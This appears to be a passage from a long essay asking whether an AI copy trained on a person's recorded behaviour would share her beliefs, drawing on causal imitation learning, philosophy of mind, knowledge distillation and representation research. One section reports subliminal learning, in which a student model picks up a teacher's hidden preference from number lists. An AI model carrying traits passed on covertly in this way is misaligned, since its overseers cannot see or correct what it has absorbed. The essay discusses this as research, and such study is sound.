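As with the coffee and tea, the copy learns only the frequency, so it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Over 200 afternoons it would accept about 100 biscuits, just as Anna would. But it would match her choice on only about 100 of those afternoons, no better than chance, because Anna follows a simple rule with no randomness and the copy chooses at random. If someone asks the copy why it took a biscuit, it may falsely answer that it was hungry, because that is what Anna says.

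The copy can do better if the record contains clues to the hidden state. Suppose Anna skips lunch half the time, and is hungry on nine in ten afternoons when she has skipped it but one in ten when she hasn't. A camera would record whether she ate lunch. A copy that always did what Anna was more likely to do, given whether she had eaten, would match her 90% of the time. One that chose at random according to the probabilities would match her 82% of the time.

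Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give a general version of this remedy. Let *s* be the situation that both the demonstrator and the learner can see, *u* what only the demonstrator can detect, and *h* the recorded history. If π_E is the demonstrator's rule, the learner should aim for

$$\pi_h(h)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_E(s,u)\mid h\right],$$

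which averages the demonstrator's action over the hidden states that the history makes likely. When the history contains no clue to hunger, the average is the even guess.

Shao and colleagues distinguish these inputs from noise that neither the demonstrator nor the learner can see. In their example, an airline's experts set profit margins using their knowledge of the season, which the data doesn't include. Operating costs unknown to the experts then push the actual prices up or down. A learner that treats the two influences alike gets the pricing rule wrong. The researchers separate the two by using older parts of the history, which works if the noise adds to the action and fades within a known time. They note that recovering the demonstrator's rule is generally impossible without some such assumptions. The assumption about time may be hard to satisfy for a person, because a medicine could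 slow Anna down for years without her realising it.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A long history helps the copy infer hidden states, but it can also mislead the copy. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking accurately from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the network itself is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to watch the road, and it drives well.

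De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous move on the screen. The network then predicted unseen demonstrations better but played worse. They also report a driving simulation in which other researchers gave one of two otherwise identical models the history of the car's position. That model had the lower prediction error, but the other model drove almost twice as far with about half as many collisions.

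*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on a common form of the mistake, in which the learner repeats the previous action. This could be a serious problem for a model that predicts a person second by second. Someone who is sitting now will almost certainly be sitting a second from now, so a copy could get a very low penalty even if it never got up.

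The copy can make a similar mistake about hidden bodily states. Suppose that when Anna has a headache, she rubs her temples and later cancels her plans for dinner. A model that predicts her behaviour should treat the rubbing as evidence of a headache. The copy has no headaches, but it will sometimes rub its temples because Anna did. It will then cancel dinner because it has just rubbed its temples, even though the gesture isn't evidence of a headache when the copy produces it.

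De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can act on any of the 2ⁿ combinations of *n* possible causes, and then find out which combination is right. To do that, one can ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where the combinations lead to the most different actions, or try the combinations out and see which scores best. Anna could answer such questions while she was alive. Scoring is harder, because there is no ready-made score for being like her, as there is for playing a game.

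Researchers have since looked for other clues to what the demonstrator was responding to. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup. Because the cup always stands next to a bowl, the robot may learn to find it by looking for the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of the demonstrator's gaze during training, so that the learner relies more on what the demonstrator looked at. Gaze data would help a copy learn whether Anna was reacting to a friend's face or to the clock behind him, but it would be less useful for a headache, which she can't look at.

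### What a learner can do without seeing everything

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains that De Haan and colleagues assumed the learner can see everything the demonstrator uses, even if it doesn't know which parts matter. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022; first presented in 2020) examines what happens when the demonstrator sees more than the learner.

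Zhang and colleagues give the example of drivers filmed by drones. A driver decides whether to accelerate partly by watching the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't record from above. In their simple case, the driver always makes the right choice, but the right choice depends on the light. To anyone with only the drone's data, the driver seems to choose at random. A clone that reproduces the observed frequencies exactly is right half the time, while the driver is always right. The clone is in the same position as the copy with the biscuits.

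They then worked out when such a learner can still succeed. One draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, including the action *X* and the outcome *Y* that the learner is supposed to reproduce. Next, one deletes every arrow that leaves *X*, so that any remaining connection between *X* and *Y* comes from something other than the action's own effects. The learner can reproduce the demonstrator's outcomes if there is a set *Z* of things it can see such that, once *Z* is known, no connection remains:

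$$(Y \perp X \mid Z)\ \text{ in the diagram without the arrows leaving } X.$$

If there is such a set, the learner succeeds by copying how often the demonstrator takes each action for each value of *Z*. Without one, the diagram alone can't guarantee success, but Zhang and colleagues show that the data sometimes make it possible anyway. The tail light fails the test because it affects both the driver's action and whether that action is a good one.

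In Anna's case, whether the condition holds depends on the outcome. Her hunger affects the number of biscuits left in the tin only through what she takes, so a copy that accepts at random half the time will empty the tin at the same average rate. Her comfort that afternoon depends on both her hunger and whether she eats a biscuit, so a copy that accepts at random can't reproduce it. A copy could therefore match Anna on many outcomes that other people care about while failing on outcomes that matter to her. Even a copy that meets the condition may not do what Anna did on a given day, because the condition concerns only how often each outcome occurs.

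Early methods based on this condition worked only for short and simple tasks. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, extended them to simulated robots that walk through mazes, which can take over a thousand steps. In one task the demonstrator knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. Because the wind also affects the robot's movement, the compass reading is correlated with the demonstrator's turns during training. A learner that relies on it walks into walls when the wind changes. Tagor and colleagues used the causal diagram to decide that the learner should ignore the compass. Their methods averaged 90% of the demonstrator's success rate, while methods that ignored causes almost always failed.

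This is encouraging, because a learner can do well without some of the demonstrator's information. But the experimenters knew the causal diagram because they built the mazes, and nobody has one for a human life. Their learners also practised in the maze, and plain cloning did much worse on long tasks even with the right inputs. To keep the calculation manageable, Tagor and colleagues also assumed that influences last only a short time, so the learner needs to consider only recent moments. That assumption fails when a childhood memory affects someone's choices 40 years later.

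### Does the copy need a body?

Supporters of an embodied view of the mind think the body is more than a source of signals that the copy doesn't receive. Anna, for example, tends to snap at people when she hasn't eaten. Her blood sugar falls, she becomes irritable and looks for food, and after a meal she calms down. On the embodied view, this disposition consists partly in how her stomach, blood and brain regulate one another. A copy with nothing to regulate could produce sentences like those of a hungry Anna, but it would not share this disposition, because it could never be hungry.

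An obvious reply is to record bodily measurements too. *Multiple physiological and behavioural parameters identification for dietary monitoring using wearable sensors*, a plan for a study, describes a wristband that tracks heart rate, blood oxygen, skin temperature and movement from five minutes before a meal until an hour after it. These measurements would give the model some of the inputs that a camera misses, as access to the blood does for the jewel.

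The makers of a copy could also ask Anna how she feels. *Glucose levels are associated with mood* found that people's moods were better when their blood sugar was higher, but that the connection weakened once the researchers accounted for how hungry people said they were. They concluded that blood sugar affects mood mostly through hunger that people consciously notice. If so, regularly asking Anna about her hunger might capture much of what matters here, though not all of it. *The Effect of Hunger on the Likelihood of Glucose Excursions* notes that a yes-or-no question may miss much of what drives people to eat. People also differ in how well they sense their own bodies, and they sometimes eat when they aren't hungry.

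Recorded signals would be enough for training but not for a copy that acts on its own. If the copy skips lunch, something has to make it hungrier, and a recording of Anna's old heartbeats can't do that. The copy would need a simulated body whose state changes with what the copy does. The simulation wouldn't have to include every cell as long as it sent the right signals at the right times. With such a body, a copy could be irritable before lunch and calm afterwards for much the same reasons as Anna. This answers most of the embodied objection as far as behaviour is concerned, but the objection still applies to dispositions that are themselves bodily, such as blushing or fainting at the sight of blood.

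The objection about missing bodily states also has less force against beliefs than against dispositions. Whether or not she has had lunch, Anna thinks the shop shuts at six, and a copy could learn this without a body. It would struggle to learn from video how her body differs from other people's, such as how long she can go without food before she gets irritable with her colleagues. With a simulated body based on averages, the copy would get hungry and tired when an average person does.

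## If the copy behaves like the person, does it believe what the person believes?

A copy trained on video of Anna could learn to leave for the shop at half past five, and to answer "six" when asked what time the shop shuts. Anna does these things because she believes the shop shuts at six. Whether the copy believes it too depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

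### What a belief might be

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have the right dispositions to act, feel and think. If Anna believes that the shop shuts at six, she is disposed to hurry at ten to six, to feel surprised if the door is locked at half past five, and to conclude at a quarter past six that she is too late. A copy with all of Anna's dispositions to act would match much of this pattern, but it would match the rest only if it had thoughts and feelings like hers.

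Daniel Dennett argues that we predict people's behaviour by assuming they are roughly rational and crediting them with beliefs and desires that make sense of what they do. In his view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has those beliefs. An interpretation that predicted Anna's behaviour in every situation would work equally well for a copy that always behaved as she would, so the copy would share her beliefs.

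On Jerry Fodor's stricter theory, having a belief means having an inner representation, something like a sentence in a language of thought, which the mind stores and uses in reasoning. A copy might leave for the shop at half past five because it had learned a timetable of Anna's movements, without representing the shop's opening hours. On Fodor's view, it would not share her belief about those hours.

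Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, as Block (1981) explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. His *Troubles with Functionalism* describes the simplest version, in which a table specifies how inputs, outputs and inner states depend on one another, and a mental state is a state in that table. Such a table contains the same information as Sandberg and Bostrom's rules *f* and *g*. By this standard, the copy would have to be an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's strict sense to share Anna's beliefs, so matching her outputs is not enough.

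Behaviour is hard to translate into beliefs because beliefs produce behaviour only in combination with desires. For example, someone who wants an ice cream will take one only if he knows it is an ice cream and isn't trying to avoid owing a favour. Block credits this argument to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach.

Suppose Anna would pay up to £20 to insure a suitcase, a figure she gets by multiplying the chance of losing it by what it is worth to her. She would buy the same insurance whether she thought the chance was 1% and valued the suitcase at £2,000, or thought the chance was 2% and valued it at £1,000. But for a ticket that pays £100 if the airline loses the suitcase, she would pay up to £1 if she believed the chance was 1%, and up to £2 if she believed it was 2%. A copy that matched her in every situation would have to pay what she would for the ticket as well as the insurance, but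 her record probably contains only the insurance.

### The box, the super-spartans and the lookup table

The LessWrong commenter's human in a box has beliefs but no behaviour. A record of such a person would contain no actions, so training could not favour one model over another. But the example is still consistent with the view that beliefs are dispositions. The person is disposed to answer if someone opens the box and asks when the shop shuts, even if nobody ever does.

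Paralysis is a harder case, because a paralysed person wouldn't answer. Block suggests defining intelligence by capacities instead of dispositions, and one can try the same with belief. A disposition links a situation to a response, and a capacity also takes the person's inner state into account. For example, if Anna's muscles worked and she wanted to answer, she would say "six". But this defines one mental state by mentioning others, which behaviourists had hoped to avoid. It also doesn't help the copy's makers, because a record without behaviour reveals capacities no better than it reveals dispositions.

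Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, argued against logical behaviourism, the doctrine that talk about minds is really talk about actual and possible behaviour. He imagined "super-spartans" who feel terrible pain but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. They may mention the pain, but only in a pleasant, even voice. *Some objections to behaviorism* presents his more extreme case, the super-super-spartans, who don't admit to pain at all. One of them may behave as if pain did not exist while thinking that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family.

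Putnam compares pain to polio. After doctors found the virus, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. He thinks pain is likewise the usual cause of wincing and crying out, rather than the behaviour itself. If beliefs also cause behaviour, a copy could show all the behaviour that Anna's belief produces without having the belief.

A copy trained on a super-super-spartan's life would learn that he never complains, but it would have no more evidence that he believes he is in pain than Anna's record contains about where she hid the ring. Putnam also imagines converting one of the milder super-spartans, who then starts to wince and reports that his pains are no worse than before. So a hidden belief could show in some situations. The copy would also have to behave as the person would after such a conversion, and nothing recorded beforehand would train it to do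 so.

Block argued that even a perfect match in all possible behaviour would not be enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies in a table. Philopedia's *Blockhead Argument* describes this table as pairing every way a conversation could have gone so far with a suitable human-like response. Unlike a list of everything in Anna's record, it also covers conversations that never took place. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence, so intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. A machine without intelligence presumably has no beliefs about shops either.

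Block thinks some inner differences don't matter. He imagines Martians who behave just like humans but whose minds work as if engineers had made different design choices. Humans might reason directly in English, for example, while Martians first translate each sentence into a logical notation. Block says it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. A copy could therefore work differently from Anna's brain and still have a mind, and the argument is about which differences would rule that out.

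Nobody could build the lookup table. A judge who typed 10 characters a second for half of a one-hour conversation would enter 18,000 characters. At about one bit per character, the judge's side alone could go in about 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ ways, a number with more than 5,400 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, a 2015 blog post, defends such tests by arguing that no memorising machine could pass them. A program that fits in a real computer can answer new questions as Anna would only by working the answers out, using the same stored information in many different situations. This is good evidence that the program has representations of some kind, but they might not be Anna's.

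*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than to its inner processes. If that is right, the machine is not a counterexample to judging minds by what they do.

Pretence is a more practical worry than lookup tables. Block grants that a system able to pretend perfectly to be intelligent would seem to have to be intelligent, and he needs the lookup table to argue otherwise. But ordinary people can pretend to have beliefs they don't hold. An actor can play a man who thinks the earth is flat, and improvise whole conversations in the role, while believing that it is round.

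### Predicting someone and being someone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, thinks a trained predictor is in much the same position as an actor. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) is about GPTs, the language models OpenAI trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. He argues that predicting what someone will write is often harder than writing something similar. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and write down the answer, 8,633, followed by the two numbers. A reader who sees only 8,633 has to factor it to predict what comes next, and nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two large enough primes on an ordinary computer.

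A person makes mistakes without trying, while a predictor has to work out which mistakes that person will make. Yudkowsky compares a predictor that then plays the person to an actress who guesses the person's errors and performs them, which doesn't make her equally prone to error. He concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. A reviewer on the forum replied that the post shows only that the training task is prediction, and hardly addresses the separate question of whether the trained model is an imitator or a simulator of people.

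The problem for beliefs is easiest to see when Anna is wrong. Suppose the shop began to shut at five last week and she hasn't heard. A model trained on recordings of her neighbours could contain both the new closing time and the information that Anna thinks the shop shuts at six. It would still predict that she will leave at half past five. Given the history of a neighbour who has read the notice on the door, it would predict a trip at half past four.

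On Dennett's view, one could say that the network knows the true closing time while the character it plays does not. The makers of a copy could accept this, because they want a copy of Anna and can ignore the rest of the network. But the network's extra knowledge might affect what the copy does in unrecorded situations, where training never checked for such an effect. One could test for this by asking the copy questions that Anna would get wrong. If it answered correctly, it would be a less accurate copy, because it would be using knowledge she lacks.

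Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, calls this the "alien actress" argument and accepts it as sound. He explains the difficulty in terms of computation. A program that simulates a person produces one possible action per run, but training requires the probability of the action the person took. Estimating that probability from the simulation may take many runs, for example about 400 to estimate a probability of 0.2 with a typical error of 0.02.

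The simulated people must also fit everything the person has done so far. The crudest method, rejection sampling, simulates many possible people and discards those whose actions differ from the person's. If each of Anna's last 20 actions had a 50% chance of happening, only about one simulated Anna in a million would be kept. Because prediction is so much harder than simulation, Wyeth expects that training might produce a very capable predictor inside the network instead of a simulated human, and that this predictor might not generalise as the human would.

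His answer is that the gap disappears for a deterministic agent, meaning one whose situation and inner state completely fix the next action. Let *F* be the rule that gives Anna's action from her history *h* and her hidden state *u*. Someone who sees only the history must calculate

$$P(a\mid h)=\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,\mathbf{1}[F(h,u)=a],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the rule gives action *a* and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every hidden state she might be in. If the learner also knows *u*, only one term remains, and a single run of *F* gives the prediction. Predicting Anna then costs no more than simulating her, so training has less reason to favour an actress over a simulation. Wyeth thinks that there may be an "attractor" around perfect prediction, a region where training would settle on a simulation.

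A video record doesn't put the learner in this position. Even if Anna's brain is deterministic, she looks random from outside, as she did with the biscuits. Wyeth therefore wants to give the learner extensive data from the person's brain and body, and to make that data gradually older so that the learner has to predict the action rather than detect a decision already made. His answer supports copies trained on more than behaviour.

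He also advises against starting from a huge general model, so that the copy doesn't start out much smarter than the person. Following that advice would remove most of the population prior. The makers would have to choose between a skeleton that contains a lot of information about people, and so might only be playing the person as a role, and one that contains little and has to learn everything from one person's life.

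### When the teacher is another network

When the original is another neural network, researchers can look inside it and compare its beliefs with the copy's, which they can't do with Anna. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network, usually so that a small model can replace a large one.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, gave the students advantages that no copy of a person would have. In many of the experiments, the student had exactly the same design as the teacher, so some setting of its weights was certain to match. It also saw all the probabilities that the teacher gave, not just one answer. For each picture, the student's penalty was in effect

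$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_s)=\sum_j p_t(j)\,\ln\frac{p_t(j)}{p_s(j)},$$

where *p*ₜ(*j*) and *p*ₛ(*j*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to category *j*. This is zero only if the two agree exactly. A student trained in this way on the breakfast example would see the figure of 0.8 for coffee straight away. The copy sees only a cup of coffee or tea each morning, and needs about 100 mornings to estimate 0.8 with a typical error of 0.04.

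Distillation worked with small networks that recognised handwritten digits. After enough examples, the student chose the same digit as its teacher for over 99% of new images. Distillation worked much less well with larger networks that sorted photographs into 100 categories. Even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic pictures, a student agreed with a teacher of identical design on less than 80% of new photographs. In other experiments, the researchers used the combined outputs of five networks as the teacher, and the best of many ways of varying the pictures raised agreement to 86%.

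Stanton and colleagues found that students differed from their teacher mainly because they often failed to match it even on the pictures they trained on. One network agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training pictures after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Missing evidence, the problem in the spider objection, could also contribute if the training pictures don't distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one, but different or more varied pictures helped only slightly. The mathematical limit on a predictor's total error assumes ideal inference, and these students' inference was well short of ideal even though a perfect solution existed.

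The researchers then gave students a head start. They set the starting weights to

$$\theta_s=\lambda\,\theta_t+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_r,$$

where θₜ is the teacher's final weights, θᵣ is a set of random weights, and λ is how far the student starts along the way to the teacher. Up to λ = 0.25, training still ended in a poor match. At λ = 0.375 the student suddenly reached almost 100% agreement on the training pictures. Starting from the weights that the teacher had *before* its own training made no difference to behaviour. Agreement on new pictures was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a random start, although the inner activity was slightly more alike.

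A human brain has no list of weights that engineers could copy into a network, and copying weights was the only head start that worked in these experiments. A skeleton trained on thousands of people might behave much like Anna from the start, which could make training easier, but the experiments didn't test that. They also used small image networks with a single kind of task, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a copy of a person would do.

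Later work has not removed the gap. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied students with the same design as their teachers, and agreement between student and teacher always fell short of 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) examined language models on mathematics and on following instructions. Distillation made the students' reasoning more like the teacher's, but this resemblance was only weakly related to the students' performance.

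Stanton and colleagues found in some experiments that a student can even become more accurate than its teacher. Most engineers would welcome this, but it means the student hasn't copied some of the teacher's mistakes. If Anna is wrong about the closing time, or thinks too badly of her brother, a faithful copy has to be wrong in the same way.

Stanton and colleagues also warn that two networks can agree often just because both are accurate. Suppose three networks learn independently and answer 55%, 75% and 95% of questions correctly. The 75% and 95% networks must agree on at least 70% of questions, even though neither has copied the other, while the 55% and 95% networks can agree on at most 60%. The researchers therefore also trained students on a different teacher, and these students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. To show that a copy has learned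 Anna's beliefs in particular, we would likewise need to compare it with a copy of someone else. If both predicted 80% of her answers, the agreement would mostly reflect beliefs that people share.

### A fondness for wolves, passed on in numbers

Distillation sometimes transfers unintended traits. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model could pick up another model's preferences from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment under varied conditions.

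Researchers instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They kept only outputs made up entirely of numbers and separators, and trained a student model on 10,000 of them without showing it the instruction. They then asked the student 50 differently worded questions about things like its favourite animal, 100 times each. Before training, one model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when given its usual opening instructions.

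At first sight, this is very promising for behavioural emulation. If a list of numbers can carry a love of wolves, the way Anna types or pauses might reveal traces of beliefs she never mentions. Each weight in a network affects many outputs, so a change that makes the network slightly more likely to produce the teacher's digits can also make it more likely to mention wolves.

Some algebra shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and something then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For an input *x*, let *J*(*x*) be a table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*(*x*)Δ. One training step on the squared differences moves the student's weights by ηΣ*J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)Δ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this movement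 and the teacher's shift is

$$\Delta^{\top}\Big(\eta\sum_x J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\Delta\Big)=\eta\sum_x\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, so for small enough changes, the student's weights never move against the teacher's shift, whether the inputs are questions about animals or lists of numbers. A student that starts with different weights has different slopes, so the terms are no longer squares and the overlap can be negative. The result also applies only to small changes, which may be why starting from the teacher's original weights did not help in Stanton and colleagues' much longer training.

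The algebra applies only roughly to the experiments, because the teacher got its preference for wolves from an instruction rather than from a change in its weights. The effect was also fragile. Nief and colleagues mostly trained students with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a limited correction to them. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions it can use. The wolf effect was strongest at a rank of 32, faded at much lower or higher ranks, and disappeared when the researchers let all the weights change. They found no effect for dolphins at any rank, and one family of models showed no effect at all.

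The student's fondness for wolves also depended on the opening instructions. When the researchers trained it with its usual instructions, which identified it as Qwen, and then tested it with instructions that identified it as ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in at most 19.9% of answers. A person's fondness doesn't normally depend on how the conversation starts, so by the dispositional standard, the student had acquired at most a small part of the trait.

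Anna shares no starting weights with any network, so the copy would have no built-in tendency to pick up her beliefs just by matching her keystrokes. Her typing may still contain evidence about her beliefs, but the copy would have to learn what that evidence means from other people's records, as it did with the pauses about jewellery.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Even when training succeeds and the copy's outputs match the person's, the two may produce those outputs in different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour, so the picture shows its output for every possible input.

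One network, which produces a picture of a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over generations by choosing the ones they liked, without a fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. They compare the first network to a human brain and the second to a language model that mimics the brain's output, though they call the analogy imperfect.

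The two skulls look identical. Inside the Picbreeder network, a left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network has no such organisation, and its two halves become symmetrical only in the last layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could make the skull wink or change the height of its mouth, while changes to the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

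Theories of belief can differ on whether each skull network "believes" that skulls are symmetrical. The networks give the same output for every input, so someone who looks only at behaviour has to give the same answer for both. Someone with Fodor's view can say that only the Picbreeder network represents the symmetry, because it stores the pattern of one side once and uses it for the other. This difference doesn't affect what the networks do now, but it would affect what happens if they changed. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent in every observation and still behave differently when someone intervenes on them.

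If Anna learned that her brother had lied about money, she might revise many of her opinions about him at once, because they all depend on her belief that he is honest. A copy with a disorganised structure might have agreed with her about him until then, but hold each opinion separately and revise only the one about money. How someone tends to revise their opinions is one of their dispositions, so this difference would matter on Schwitzgebel's and Dennett's views as well as on Fodor's.

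Kumar and colleagues looked for the same fault in a language model. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but was wrong in all three when asked about the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as if its arithmetic depended on what it was counting. They admit that such mistakes are harder to find in newer models, but argue that the inner disorder could remain even after the mistakes have gone. That is possible, but we would also expect behaviour to improve if the disorder had decreased.

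The experiment is also a limited analogy because the network was trained on a single picture, which it could reproduce point by point without representing faces in general. The skeleton AI would have to predict the behaviour of thousands of people in millions of situations, and a model that handled each case separately would need a lot of capacity and generalise poorly. Kumar and colleagues present their view as a hypothesis and say that other ways of training might avoid the problem.

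### Do networks arrive at the same representations?

Other researchers think that successful networks become more alike inside, even when they start from different weights. A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between points in one become more like the distances between the matching points in the other. For example, a vision model might place pictures of a wolf and a dog close together, and a language model might do the same with their captions. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they name after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

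If people converge on it too, a copy could have inner representations like Anna's without sharing her starting weights, because having to predict the same world would force both towards representing its structure. This would meet much of Fodor's demand and suggest that the disorganised skull is an exception.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Some common measures give unrelated networks a positive score by chance, and the score rises with the number of dimensions in the representation. Larger models usually have more dimensions, so they look more alike even when they aren't. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so their best match is more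 likely to be high by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the picture-caption pairs, so that a picture of a wolf might go with a caption about a bridge, and measured how similar the networks still looked. They counted only similarity above that level. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures.

One measure compares all the distances between points at once. The correction lowered its correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure counts how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 1% (10/1,023), regardless of the models' size. So with better language models, the nearest neighbours overlapped more, but the distances between items did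 not become more alike. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that studies can reach different conclusions because they use different criteria for alignment. They add that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says that there is still no consensus on what the models are converging to. Most of the evidence comes from models of pictures and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored convergence in models that predict how actions change a situation. A copy of a person would need to make such predictions.

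*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that finding similar inner structures in two models does not establish what those structures represent, and suggests testing how a system uses them in a task. For the copy, this would mean checking whether the structure that seems to represent the shop's closing time also makes it go out at half past five. Engineers can check this by changing the structure and watching what the copy does, but making the same change in Anna would be much harder.

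Convergence is also too general to account for most of the beliefs that make someone an individual. Anna and her brother both think that wolves are more like dogs than like bridges, and a good copy of either would probably agree. They can share all such judgements and still disagree about whether their mother treated them fairly. If training does move every capable model towards the same picture of the world, that will help the copy match the beliefs Anna shares with everyone else. Where her beliefs are unusual or mistaken, only her own record can move the copy away from that picture.

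## Would the copy go on learning as the person would?

A person's dispositions include how they would change their mind. If Anna's brother apologised for lying about money, she might forgive him that evening, a year later, or never. She will also pick up new skills and interests after the record ends. Engineers usually stop training a model at some point and then leave its weights fixed. A copy of Anna treated this way would keep the opinions she held on the last day of the record, and it would become less like her every year.

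AI researchers call the ability to keep learning in this way continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that most current AI systems don't have it. Someone can explain a topic to a language model in one conversation and find that the model doesn't remember it in the next. Within a conversation, the model can use everything said so far because it is all in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take as input. A frozen copy could therefore be told on Monday that the shop now shuts at five and act on this on Tuesday, as long as Monday's conversation was still in the window. People disagree about whether keeping information in the window can replace the larger changes that years of experience make to a brain.

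### The argument from fixed weights

Steven Byrnes, who thinks that inborn reactions guide what the rest of the brain learns, argued in March 2026 that imitation learning can't teach a model to go on learning as its demonstrator does. Let θₖ be the state of the connections in Anna's brain at moment *k*, and *e*ₖ what she experiences then. Her brain follows some rule *U* that changes the connections:

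$$\theta_{k+1}=U(\theta_k,e_k).$$

The person's behaviour depends on the state of her connections, θₖ, which keeps changing. The copy's weights stay fixed after training, so only the temporary activity in its network can change in response to new input. To match her, the copy has to use that activity to predict what she would do after the many changes to her connections since the record ended.

Byrnes's example is a program that learns to play the video game Breakout. It starts with random weights and improves by adjusting them over a million rounds. Suppose an imitator watches the whole process, learns to predict the program's moves, and then has its weights frozen. The imitator may play as well as the program did at any stage it saw. The program would keep improving over the next ten million moves and find new strategies, but Byrnes thinks the imitator would not.

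He accepts that an ideal predictor whose hypotheses included every program would succeed, because one of those programs would be the one that learns Breakout. But a real network can only implement the functions its design allows.

A commenter on the post made the argument more precise. Most of today's language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers, each building on the results of earlier layers. A longer input gives every layer more to process but doesn't add layers. A network with 100 layers can therefore carry out only roughly 100 steps of learning in which each depends on the last, while the Breakout program goes through millions.

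Some learning doesn't need a long chain of steps. If Anna takes the same bus for 100 mornings, her opinion of its punctuality depends mainly on how many times it was late, and a network can count those mornings all at once. Learning is harder to imitate when a person needs one lesson to understand the next, as in learning a language or a trade. Byrnes grants that a network's temporary activity can imitate a few steps of learning, and perhaps whatever a person can work out in a minute. He also thinks language models are good at imitating a man, Joe, as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But he thinks they can't imitate how Joe gets from one to the other, at least not in a way that would carry over to years spent on a subject absent from the training data.

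### Textbooks in the context window

Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices. Engineers train a language model on text from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put several textbooks on the subject into the context window and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

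His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without knowing how to multiply matrices. A student might need months with the books, but each chapter she understood would change her brain and help her understand the next. The model would process all the books with the same weights every time it produced a word.

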